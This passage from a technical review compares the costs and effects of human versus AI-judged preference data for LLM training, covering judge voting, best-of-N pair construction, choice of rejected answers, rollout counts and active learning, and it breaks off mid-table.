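Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and several did worse than both. Llama's summarization policies won 52% to 56% of comparisons when trained on mixtures, compared with 59% on human data alone and 72% on synthetic data alone. A developer who spends 99% of the budget on human data gets 9,900 human pairs instead of 10,000, plus about 6,700 synthetic ones. Losing 100 human pairs is unlikely to lower the win rate by several points, so the drop probably came from adding the synthetic pairs, even though they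 worked well by themselves.

One possible reason is that the two datasets teach different ways of writing. Summaries from the mixed policies averaged 37 tokens, compared with 92 after synthetic training and 213 after human training. Lee and colleagues had pooled AI and human labels without measurable harm, but both sets of labels covered the same kind of answers. Banerjee's team did not have people label some of the synthetic pairs, which would have added human judgement without adding a second style of answer. Their result suggests that it is risky to pool two datasets according to their share of the budget, but it does not show whether a few well-chosen human labels would help.

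### Why SHP made the models worse

Human data also varied widely in quality. Training on SHP left all three base models worse at helpfulness than before any training. Anthropic's data gave results between those of SHP and HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from the same collection. (The paper's appendix describes Anthropic's data as a test set only, so the details of that comparison are unclear.)

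SHP labels one Reddit comment as better than another if it was posted later but has a higher score, so its labels partly measure engagement. The comments are also written in a forum style rather than an assistant's, and a policy trained to imitate the preferred ones may be marked down by the final judge for that style. Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair per post, and requiring the winner to have more than twice the loser's score. SHP still performed worse than HelpSteer3 after this filtering.

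The $1.30 price makes little sense for SHP, since nobody paid Reddit users to vote. But the SHP data made the models worse, so it would not have been worth buying even at a lower price.

### The bill for 105,000 synthetic pairs

The appendix gives the number of tokens each model read and wrote, along with prices from a commercial provider of open models in July 2026. The 8-billion-parameter generator cost $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.08 per million written. The judge cost $0.29 and $0.59. The judging bill for helpfulness was therefore

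957.73 × $0.29 + 1,313.43 × $0.59 = $1,052.67

where the first number in each product is in millions of tokens. The whole bill was as follows.

| | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the text | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging, 32 votes per pair | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Pairs left after filtering and removing ties | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Cost per pair with two votes | $0.0008 | $0.0013 |

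Judging took 98.5% of the money for helpfulness and 99.4% for summarization. The judge wrote an average of 388 tokens per helpfulness verdict because it had to explain its choice, and it produced almost 3.4 million such verdicts. A single verdict cost $0.0003, about twice as much as generating all the text behind a finished pair.

Two votes per pair, one in each order, would have cost about $66 instead of $1,053. The $987 saved would pay for a generator about 60 times as expensive per token. If weak synthetic answers caused the plateau, as the team suspects, spending the money on a better generator would have been more promising than buying 30 extra votes per pair. The team did not test either change.

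### What repeated votes buy

On helpfulness, an average of 91.9% of the 32 votes on a pair matched the majority, so a single randomly chosen vote would have given the same label 91.9% of the time. If we treat the other 8.1% as random error, then by the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, a developer using one vote per pair would need about 1.4 times as many pairs to get the same information on close calls. For summaries, where 88.1% of votes matched, the developer would need about 1.7 times as many. Using one vote instead of 32 would have cut the price of a helpfulness pair by a factor of 22, so the developer would have spent about a fifteenth as much even after buying 1.4 times as many pairs.

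*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, based on 50 verdicts per question. A 100-question test with one vote per question would contain about 14 wrong outcomes, and taking the majority of 11 votes would reduce that to about 5. The study measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are, so it does not count mistakes the judge makes every time.

Asking the judge the same question again cannot remove those mistakes. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of error on most pairs, but a 90% chance on one misleading pair in ten. A single vote is then wrong on 18% of pairs, the majority of three votes on 12%, and the majority of nine on 10%. Almost all the mistakes that remain after nine votes are on the misleading pairs, where more votes would only make the judge more consistently wrong. If the misleading answers are all long, the labels will still have a length bias.

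Taking 32 votes can add little to an AI judge's scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports benchmark results for J1, a family of judges built on Llama models. Voting raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human preferences from 60.3% to 60.6%, and its accuracy on questions with a correct answer from 59.2% to 61.9%. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained 0.7 and 0.8 points on the same two measures.

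Extra votes can make AI judges' approvals less reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested this by having judges check whether an answer was correct, a different task from choosing the better of two answers. Each call went to one of eight AI judges at random. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a single call accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote of nine calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers and 53.4% of wrong ones.

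Voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by only 2.6%, so a larger share of the approved answers were wrong. If half the candidates are correct, the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 64.7% to 64.1%. Voting didn't work because the judges' errors overlapped too much. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

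On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, this increased the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses a small set of labelled examples to estimate how many candidates and judge calls to buy. On new questions, it came within 0.1 points of the best plan in hindsight on both MATH-500 and GPQA. Always using nine judge calls lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, because each call cost as much as another candidate. Always using one call lost 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA. Developers therefore have to measure whether extra votes help on each task. The 32 votes in Banerjee's experiment may have been less useful than votes from different models, since they all came from one judge.

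Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. On 1,000 preference pairs with known answers, nine models from seven families had a φ of 0.44, so their nine votes were worth two. A panel of 32 judges with the same correlation would be worth 2.2. The nine-judge majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. Asking the models to reason first did not help on a related language task, where their errors became more alike.

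How a developer combines a judge's votes can matter more than how many there are. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares ways of combining two calls to a judge that can also declare a tie, with the responses shown in a different order each time. Choosing the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on one benchmark. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. Averaging costs nothing extra if the developer can see the probabilities.

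### Small judges trained on human labels

A developer can train a judge on some human labels instead of paying for more votes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares these options on people's preferences about advertising in AI answers. A majority vote of eight judges not trained on human preferences was about as accurate as the best single one, at 47.9% against 48.1% on one measure and 50.4% against 50.3% on another. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge with that training did better than the majority vote.

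The judge can be much smaller than that. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of Anthropic's dialogue data and had it label the rest. They then trained some policies of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on its labels and others on the human labels for the same pairs. When scored by a separate reward model, the policies trained on the small judge's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, or better. GPT-4 preferred the two kinds of policy about equally often, though it compared them on only 100 prompts.

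This is surprising, because the small judge agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs. If the disagreements were random errors, a close comparison would need 22 times as many labels. But most were on pairs where the choice mattered little. When the judge and the human labeller agreed, the reward model scored the preferred answer 2.27 points higher on average. When they disagreed, it scored the human's choice only 0.36 points higher on average, and it scored the judge's choice higher 44.3% of the time.

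Another of Tao and Li's experiments shows that good labels were not the only source of improvement. They trained a policy only on the pairs where the small judge had disagreed with people. It still scored 1.79 points higher than the untrained model, while a policy trained on all the judge's labels scored 2.61 points higher. Both policies had first learned to imitate the chosen answers, which probably accounts for much of the gain. A test like this can miss real differences in label quality.

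Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, took the same idea further by giving less weight to pairs on which the small judge was unsure. The weight on each pair is

weight = 2 × (σ(score gap) − 0.5)

so a pair with equal scores counts for nothing, a one-point gap gives a weight of 0.46, and a two-point gap gives 0.76. The judges had at most half a billion parameters and learned from 30% of the human labels. Policies trained on their weighted labels beat those trained on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons. On Anthropic's data, a judge trained on 20% of the labels gave a score of 70.3%, against 69.7% for the full human set.

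Reward models, not people, gave these scores, which come from single training runs. The scores show how often each policy improved on the SFT model it started from, and those SFT models were trained on different labels. A policy could therefore score higher partly because its SFT model was worse.

A small judge is cheap to run, but the labels needed to train it may be expensive. Twenty per cent of Anthropic's data is about 34,000 pairs, which would cost $44,200 at Banerjee's price of $1.30 a pair. Tao and Li also got results close to those from human labels after training the judge on a sixteenth of the data, or roughly 6,250 pairs. Labelling those would still cost $8,125, far more than the few hundred dollars at which synthetic data plateaued. A trained judge makes more sense for a developer who already has human labels or can use the judge again on later datasets.

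### Answers, labels and the final judge

Tao and Li's experiment isolates the effect of the labels because both policies learned from the same answers. Banerjee's doesn't, because the human and synthetic datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, and the SFT stage trained each policy to imitate the preferred answers directly. On summarization, one policy learned to imitate text from a dataset published in 2020, and the other learned to imitate a much newer model. The synthetic data may have won because of who wrote the answers, which is the point Sharma and colleagues made about strong models. Measuring label quality would have required people to label the synthetic pairs, or Qwen3-32B to relabel the human ones.

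The final judge may also have favoured the policies trained on synthetic data, because their training labels were made to nearly the same standard it used. When labelling summaries, Qwen3-32B was told to consider coverage, accuracy and coherence, and to put less weight on tone. The final judge's instructions were very similar, with extra rules against padding and unfinished drafts. A simple preference for longer answers cannot explain the lead of the policies trained on synthetic data, because they wrote shorter answers than the human-trained policies on both tasks.

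Two members of the team checked the final judge by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points. On summaries, the judge agreed with the two people 78% and 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time (a kappa of 0.21). Because that is not much better than chance, this check is weak evidence of whether the judge ranks summaries as people would.

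Asking people to compare the finished policies would have given a more direct answer. Under a rule in Lee (2026), *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a 90% chance of detecting a difference requires about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is how far the true win rate is from 50%. If people preferred one policy 60% of the time, 263 judgements would be enough and would cost $342 at $1.30 each. A 55% preference would require 1,052 judgements, costing $1,368. Either would have been a small addition to a study with a $13,000 human-data budget.

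Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their generator was small, all the policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They used only open-weight models so that they could count every token, and they don't know whether a leading commercial generator or judge would raise the plateau or change the budget at which human data catches up.

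### How much a human label really costs

The comparison also depends on the price of $1.30, which Banerjee and colleagues derived from the crowdworker costs of at least $60,000 in the study behind *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Those workers invented ways to provoke an AI model into harmful replies, though some saved time by reusing one insult template. Comparing two finished answers may take much less time.

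Other projects have paid very different amounts. For the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes. Their annotators could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. At Tencent, Li and colleagues had three people label each pair, for 6.3 yuan. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the price of having a person classify one TikTok comment as hateful or not at $0.083, about 25 seconds of work at the study's pay rate of £9 an hour.

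| Source | Item labelled | Human price | AI price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Pair of summaries | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 |
| Li and colleagues | All the answers to one prompt | about ¥150 | ¥0.32 | about 470 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | One comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 80 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Helpfulness pair, including the text | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
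| Liu and colleagues | Preference pair | $0.10 to $0.70 | not given | n/a |

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether their conclusions depended on the price of human data, but only from $1.00 to $1.60. The 10,000-pair human dataset would cost $7,000 at $0.70 a pair and $1,000 at $0.10, the same as their largest synthetic budget. The Llama and Qwen policies trained on those 10,000 pairs beat the best synthetic results on helpfulness, so at $0.10 human data would be the better choice on that task at equal cost for two of the three models. Synthetic data would still lead on summarization, because human data never caught up at any dataset size they tried.

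Using two votes instead of 32 would also make synthetic helpfulness pairs 13 times cheaper, the same reduction as going from $1.30 to $0.10 for human pairs, and would bring the price ratio back to about 130. But cheaper human pairs would be more useful. HelpSteer3 was still improving the policies at 10,000 pairs, whereas the synthetic curves were already flat or falling at $1,000, so buying more of the same synthetic pairs would add little.

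## How many candidates to generate for each label

Banerjee's team generated two candidates for every pair they labelled. A developer can instead generate many candidates and build the pair from the best of them. The same budget then buys fewer pairs, but each may be more informative. With an AI judge, at the illustrative prices used earlier, a pair built from 16 candidates has to be as informative as four and a half ordinary pairs to be worth its cost.

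Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In their main experiment, a pair from 16 candidates was about as useful as four pairs from two candidates. At that rate, the two options cost close to the same with an AI judge, but using 16 candidates costs much less with human labellers. However, the comparison counts each pair as one label, and finding the best of 16 answers takes much more work than comparing two.

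### What a best-of-N pair teaches

To make a best-of-N pair, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a labeller picks the best one. The rejected answer is either the worst of the others or one chosen from them at random. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

The mathematics is simplest if the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. The odds of the data showing A preferred to B, instead of B to A, then depend only on how often each answer is chosen and how often it is rejected. The Bradley-Terry model turns the logarithm of those odds into a difference in scores, so with unlimited data the reward model learns

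r(y) = log(chance that y is chosen / chance that y is rejected) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The chance that y is the best of N answers is F(y)^N − G(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability that a random answer is no better than y and G(y) is the probability that it is strictly worse. The first term is the chance that none of the N answers is better than y, and the second term removes the cases in which they are all worse.

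Suppose a model has only four possible answers to a prompt (poor, fair, good and excellent) and writes each a quarter of the time. With N = 2, the excellent answer is chosen with probability 1 − 0.75², or 0.4375, and rejected with probability 0.25. Its score is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, log(1.75), or 0.56. The poor answer scores log(0.25), or −1.39, so the gap between them is 1.95. The table repeats the calculation for larger N.

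| N | Excellent answer chosen | Gap, excellent to good | Gap, excellent to poor | Pairs that compare fair with poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 0.34 | 1.9 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.99 | 5.2 | 2.1% |
| 8 | 90% | 2.2 | 11.0 | 0.13% |
| 16 | 99% | 4.6 | 22.2 | 0.0005% |

The learned scores rank the four answers correctly at every N, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the labeller makes no mistakes and there are no ties. The gaps between the scores grow roughly in proportion to N. Once N is large, each extra candidate adds log(1/0.75), or about 0.29, to the gap between excellent and good.

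These gaps depend on how often the model writes answers of each rank, not on how much better one answer is than another. The table would be the same even if the good answer were only slightly better than the fair one. The scale of the rewards also matters if the developer goes on to reinforcement learning. The best policy under the penalty depends on r/β, so multiplying every reward by eight without changing β has the same effect as dividing β by eight.

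In practice, the rejected answer comes from the same N candidates as the chosen one, so the chosen one is always better. The training loss then keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. If the model's scores have a fixed limit, though, its solution approaches that of the simplified version as N grows. Pukdee and colleagues show that the difference between the two solutions shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected answer is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst candidate.

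### Wider gaps but a narrower range of comparisons

Wide gaps make a reward model easier to train, because it puts two answers in the wrong order only if its error is larger than the gap between them. The same three researchers tested this in an earlier paper, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), by spreading out an artificial set of scores evenly without changing their order. A small network trained on comparisons from the spread-out scores ranked answers more accurately, especially when it had few pairs to learn from.

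As the last column of the table shows, the share of pairs that compare the fair answer with the poor one falls from one in 12 at N = 2 to about one in 200,000 at N = 16. Almost every pair at N = 16 compares the excellent answer with one of the others, so the labels reveal little about how the others rank. If the rejected answer is the worst of the 16, 98% of the pairs compare excellent with poor, so the range of comparisons is even narrower.

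Pukdee and colleagues use the term "connectivity" for the range of comparisons. They take any two reward functions that the model could learn and measure how much their score gaps differ on the training pairs and on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the training difference to the test difference across all such functions. When it is low, two reward functions can have almost identical score gaps on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs.

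They also measured both quantities on existing datasets and trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions, with labels from a Skywork reward model. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2% of the time. SHP came second at 78.4%, ahead of Anthropic's dialogue data at 74.0%. SHP had smaller gaps than Anthropic's data but more than four times the connectivity to the test pairs. Connectivity did not fully predict accuracy, though, because a fourth dataset, about safety, had the lowest connectivity of all and still scored 74.8%. SHP is the same Reddit data that made Banerjee's policies worse, so a dataset can train a fairly accurate reward model and still be bad for a policy to imitate.

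The later paper combines the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy:

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a clear gap − constant × complexity / (N² × connectivity)

Complexity describes how hard it is to fit the reward model from limited data, and it shrinks as the number of labelled pairs, n, grows. Raising the number of candidates per label, N, from 2 to 16 multiplies N² by 64, so the error term shrinks unless connectivity falls by a factor of more than 64. With plenty of labelled pairs, the error term is already small, so extra candidates help little.

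The rate at which connectivity falls is less certain. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower limit on connectivity that shrinks exponentially with N, but their upper limit levels off, so connectivity could fall much more slowly. In their experiments, connectivity did fall as N rose. On synthetic data with 16 possible answers, larger N was better when there were few pairs, but with 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

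They therefore advise generating more candidates for each label when labels are scarce. If labels are cheap, as with an AI judge, they recommend using few candidates and spending the savings on more pairs.

### When 16 candidates are cheaper than two

To test this on real text, Pukdee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer UltraFeedback prompts. A Skywork reward model picked the best of the N answers to each prompt and also labelled the test pairs. The reward model being trained, a frozen Llama with one new layer on top, was as accurate with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2. Unlike in the synthetic experiment, N = 2 never overtook the larger N, even with the most data.

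The first option needs 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 candidates, and the second needs 8,192 × 2 = 16,384. So the developer generates 16,384 more candidates and saves 6,144 labels. If each pair costs one label, N = 16 is cheaper when

price of a label > (16,384 / 6,144) × price of a candidate ≈ 2.7 × price of a candidate

A human label at $1 costs 1,000 times the illustrative candidate price, so N = 16 would cut the total cost from about $8,200 to $2,100. An AI label at $0.002 costs only twice as much as a candidate, just below the threshold at which N = 16 saves money. If the developer runs the judge in both orders, an AI label costs four times as much as a candidate, and N = 16 is cheaper again.

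The assumption that each pair needs only one label is a problem. A knockout tournament among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons, with eight in the first round, four in the second, two in the third and one in the last. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of N takes extra effort, but they say a tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, which for 16 candidates is four, the number of rounds. No method that only compares two answers at a time can find the best in fewer than 15 comparisons, because each of the other 15 candidates has to lose at least once and each comparison produces only one loser.

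| Method | Comparisons | Cost with people | Cost with an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 8,192 | $8,208 | $33 |
| N = 16, one label per pair | 2,048 | $2,081 | $37 |
| N = 16, four comparisons per pair | 8,192 | $8,225 | $49 |
| N = 16, 15 comparisons per pair | 30,720 | $30,753 | $94 |

Even with the mistaken count of four, N = 16 needs the same number of comparisons as N = 2 and twice as many candidates. With the correct count, it needs nearly four times as many comparisons. Finding the worst candidate as well takes another seven comparisons per prompt, since the worst must be among the eight that lost in the first round, and brings the total to 45,056.

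A tournament also produces 15 labelled comparisons per prompt. Throwing away 14 of them would be wasteful, so the developer could train on all 30,720. The experiment does not show how much this would help, because comparisons from the same prompt overlap and many would be between mediocre answers. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a compromise used for models trained with DPO. The models' developers had an AI judge rate several answers to each prompt, then drew up to four pairs per prompt, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points.

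### Picking the best without a tournament

A person may be able to pick the best of 16 candidates without comparing them two at a time. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of choosing among images. N = 16 saves money only if the choice costs less than about four ordinary comparisons, because it replaces four pairs with one.

Text takes longer to read than a picture. If annotators charge by the word, as Google's annotation service did, they charge for 450 words to compare two 200-word answers to a 50-word question. With 16 answers, they charge for 3,250 words, about seven times as many, so N = 16 is not worth the extra cost. In Google's summary task, a post and two summaries came to 304 words. If each summary was about 30 words, the post with 16 summaries would be 724 words, only 2.4 times as many. N = 16 could then be worth the extra cost, if people can keep 16 summaries in mind and choose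 well among them.

An AI judge can score each candidate separately. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes a recipe in which the model wrote four answers to each prompt, a judge gave each an integer score from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Finding the best and worst of four answers through comparisons would also take four judgements, but the judge would have to read two answers for each one instead of one.

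Separate scoring does not make N = 16 cheaper than N = 2 when the scorer's output is the final label. Every candidate then costs one generation and one score, so the 32,768 candidates for N = 16 cost exactly twice as much as the 16,384 for N = 2, whatever the prices. The UltraFeedback experiment used the Skywork model's scores as final labels, so N = 2 was cheaper there.

Generating many candidates makes much more sense when a cheap scorer picks two of the 16 and a person labels only that pair. With generation and scoring both at $0.001 per candidate, 2,048 pairs would cost about $2,114, compared with $8,208 for 8,192 human-labelled pairs at N = 2. N = 16 would be cheaper whenever a human label cost more than about $0.008. This assumes the pairs are as informative as those in the experiment, which requires the scorer and the person to agree fairly well on which answers are good.

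If the scorer that selects answers for labelling favours something other than quality, generating more candidates can make that bias worse. Suppose the scorer's rating is the sum of an answer's quality and its length, both measured in standard deviations, and the two are unrelated. The top-rated of two answers is on average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and length, and the top-rated of 16 is 1.25 above in both. The pair selected from 16 therefore differs more clearly in quality, but equally clearly in length. A labeller can reverse the order of the pair but can't bring back a short, good answer that the scorer passed over. The developers of LLM-jp-4 limited this problem by discarding pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

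The theory assumes a labeller without errors, and the UltraFeedback experiment used the same reward model for training and test labels, so neither could reveal this kind of bias. Pukdee and colleagues also did not train a policy with their reward model.

### Which candidates to generate

The gap between two answers also grows faster when a larger share of the candidates falls between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues call this share the between mass. In the four-answer example, three of the four answers are no better than good, so the gap between excellent and good grows by log(1/0.75), or 0.29, per candidate. The gap between good and fair grows by log(0.75/0.50), or 0.41. If the model instead wrote the good answer 55% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, F would be 0.85 for good and 0.30 for fair, and the gap between them would grow by log(0.85/0.30), or 1.04, per candidate.

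A developer can therefore choose which distinctions the reward model learns best through the kind of answers it generates. For safety, the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable replies, so the advice is to generate many replies that are flawed but not dangerous. For mathematics, the advice is to generate nearly correct solutions, using a model strong enough to get close but not so strong that it almost always succeeds. For general instructions, the candidates should cover the range from middling to very good.

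To test the advice, Pukdee and colleagues changed the mix of candidates and trained reward models on 512 pairs at N = 4. They scored each candidate, then made those in a band covering 30% of the score range either more or less common. By the procedure they describe, the band's share of candidates rose to about 68% or fell to about 8%.

As the theory predicts, adding more low-scoring replies gave the clearest improvement on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and replies labelled for harmlessness, while adding more high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy.

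The mathematics experiment used GSM8K. Each test pair set a correct solution against the wrong solution that the Skywork model rated highest. Making top-scoring solutions more common lowered accuracy, as predicted, but the best results came from making middle-scoring ones rarer. The proposed explanation for this apparent conflict with the advice is that Llama was already so good at these problems that its middle-scoring solutions were as strong as the correct ones in the test set. The wrong solutions in the test scored about 15 on average, while both the correct ones and most of Llama's output scored about 25. Making middle-scoring solutions rarer increased the share of weaker solutions, some of them in the useful range, but it also increased the share of top-scoring ones.

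This result is also hard to interpret because the Skywork model was poor at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The team had to drop test pairs unless the model scored the correct solution at least two points higher. On general instructions, accuracy fell when candidates were concentrated in the middle or upper part of the range and rose when there were fewer candidates there, which fits the advice to spread them out.

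Changing the mix requires extra generation. When the team made a band more common, they kept only about 44% of the answers generated, so four candidates took about nine attempts. Changing the mix also requires a scorer before labelling starts. The paper also suggests using a weaker or stronger model to write the candidates. That would avoid most of this extra work.

### Which answer to reject as N grows

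With many candidates, the natural choice is to pair the best with the worst. Pukdee and colleagues found that this trained a more accurate reward model than pairing the best with a random candidate when there were few pairs, and a similarly accurate one when there were many. They tested at most 16 candidates.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated up to 400 candidates per prompt, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and trained policies directly with DPO on pairs of the best and worst candidates. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 test rose from 45.2% with five candidates per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

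To find out why, the team picked seven answers from each set of 200: the best, the worst, and those closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Starting from each of four models, they then trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from using the answer two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one.

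| Starting model | Best and worst of 5 | Best and worst of 200 | Best of 200, rejecting two standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 16.6% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 45.2% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 16.0% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 33.5% | 34.2% |

For three of the four models, 195 extra candidates barely helped or did harm when the worst answer was used as the rejected one. Changing only which answer was rejected made the extra candidates useful.

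Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, because training on the best and worst answers gave the lowest loss but not the best policy. They argue that the gap in reward becomes so large that the policy can learn little more from the loss. But DPO uses only which answer won, not ArmoRM's scores. A more likely version of the argument is that the worst of 200 answers is often strange in some obvious way, so the policy can learn to avoid it without learning much about quality. They did not examine the rejected answers to check this.

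They also offer a simpler recipe that uses the worst of five random candidates as the rejected answer and the best of all N as the chosen one. With this recipe, win rates rose fairly steadily as N grew to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama Instruct. The team describes the worst of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below average. If scores follow a normal distribution, as they assume, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. So the rejected answer does not need an exact score, as long as it is clearly worse than the chosen one without being extreme.

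Choosing a rejected answer that is too good is a bigger mistake. When Llama Instruct was trained with the best answer as the chosen one and an answer two standard deviations above average as the rejected one, its win rate was only 25.9%, up from 23.8% before DPO. Moving the chosen answer from average to best also raised the win rate, from 38.8% to 48.1%, when the rejected answer was fixed at two standard deviations below average. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answer and less on the rejected one. That seems right once the two differ enough in quality.

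These gains require generating many candidates. For 10,000 prompts, generating five candidates each produces 50,000 answers and costs $50 at the illustrative price, before scoring. Generating 200 each produces two million answers and costs $2,000. With the extra candidates, Llama Instruct gained about three points. Xiao and colleagues were studying how to use a large supply of candidates, so they did not test whether spending the extra $1,950 on new prompts would have helped more.

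### More answers or more prompts

That question has had more attention in reinforcement learning, where researchers call the policy's answers rollouts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived a limit on how far the average reward in a sample can be from its true value. With m prompts and N rollouts per prompt, the part of the limit that comes from sampling is proportional to

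1/√m + 1/√(m × N)

If every rollout costs the same, the budget fixes m × N and therefore the second term. The first term is smallest when m is as large as possible, so the best choice is one rollout per prompt. Using 16 rollouts per prompt, with the same total number of rollouts, makes the sum of the two terms two and a half times as large.

The answer changes when reading the prompt is expensive, because the model can read it once and write several answers. The best number is then

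N = (cost of reading a prompt / cost of writing an answer)^(2/3)

or 1 if that is larger. Suppose a prompt contains a 10,000-token document, each answer is 200 tokens, and writing a token costs four times as much as reading one. Reading then costs 12.5 times as much as writing an answer, and the formula gives 5.4, or five in practice. A second version of the rule also favours more rollouts when answers to the same prompt vary widely in reward and prompts differ little from one another.

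This rule is unsuitable for setting the number of candidates for a labelled pair, because it concerns how precisely a sample measures a policy's reward. A preference pair also needs at least two answers. Tang and colleagues state that their analysis gives no rule for how many preference labels to buy. The rule is not a complete guide to training either, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of one.

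In training experiments, however, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the total budget and then levelled off. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found this in about 120,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On easier problems, with 32 problems per update, 512 rollouts was still best at the largest budgets, and using up to 2,048 did not help. The best number was lower on hard problems, where a large group of rollouts is often wasted on a problem the model cannot solve at all.

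Cheng and colleagues note that, in simple theory, more updates should help more than more rollouts. They attribute their different result to interference, in which learning one problem makes the model worse at another. Larger groups of rollouts spread the improvement more evenly across problems, so fewer problems end up with no correct answers. With only 500 training problems, the best number of rollouts was 256, because longer training led to overfitting.

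A smaller experiment is closer to the theory. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model converged in about 100 rounds with four rollouts and about 200 rounds with one. Using four rollouts therefore took half as many rounds but twice as many answers, and it did not improve accuracy on new questions. The extra rollouts may have helped so little because the experiment left out the comparison within each group that GRPO relies on.

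Cheng's team used programs to check the answers, so scoring cost almost nothing. An AI judge that scores answers one at a time adds the same cost to every rollout, whatever the group size. If the judge instead compares every pair, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size, and a group of 512 needs 130,816.

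## Choosing which pairs to label, or labelling none

A developer who has generated 30 candidates for a prompt has to decide which two to label. Choosing at random wastes most of the candidates, but finding the best and worst means paying a judge to read all 30. Active learning is a compromise in which a cheap model predicts how good each candidate is and the developer pays to label one promising pair. That label then improves the model's later predictions.

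Melikidze and colleagues presented a system of this kind, ActiveUltraFeedback, at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 and used it to compare nine ways of choosing the pair. With their two new rules, the judge read only two answers per prompt, yet the resulting policies were much better than those from random selection. A rule that needed no judge produced slightly better policies than the new rules, but the reward model trained on its pairs was poor.

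### How the rules choose a pair

The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt. A frozen Skywork reward model turned each answer into a list of numbers, from which 20 small networks each predicted a score. The average of the 20 predictions is the answer's predicted score, and their spread measures its uncertainty. After every 64 prompts, the team retrained the networks on the labels collected so far.

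Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and five of the answers have these invented scores.

| Answer | Predicted score | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
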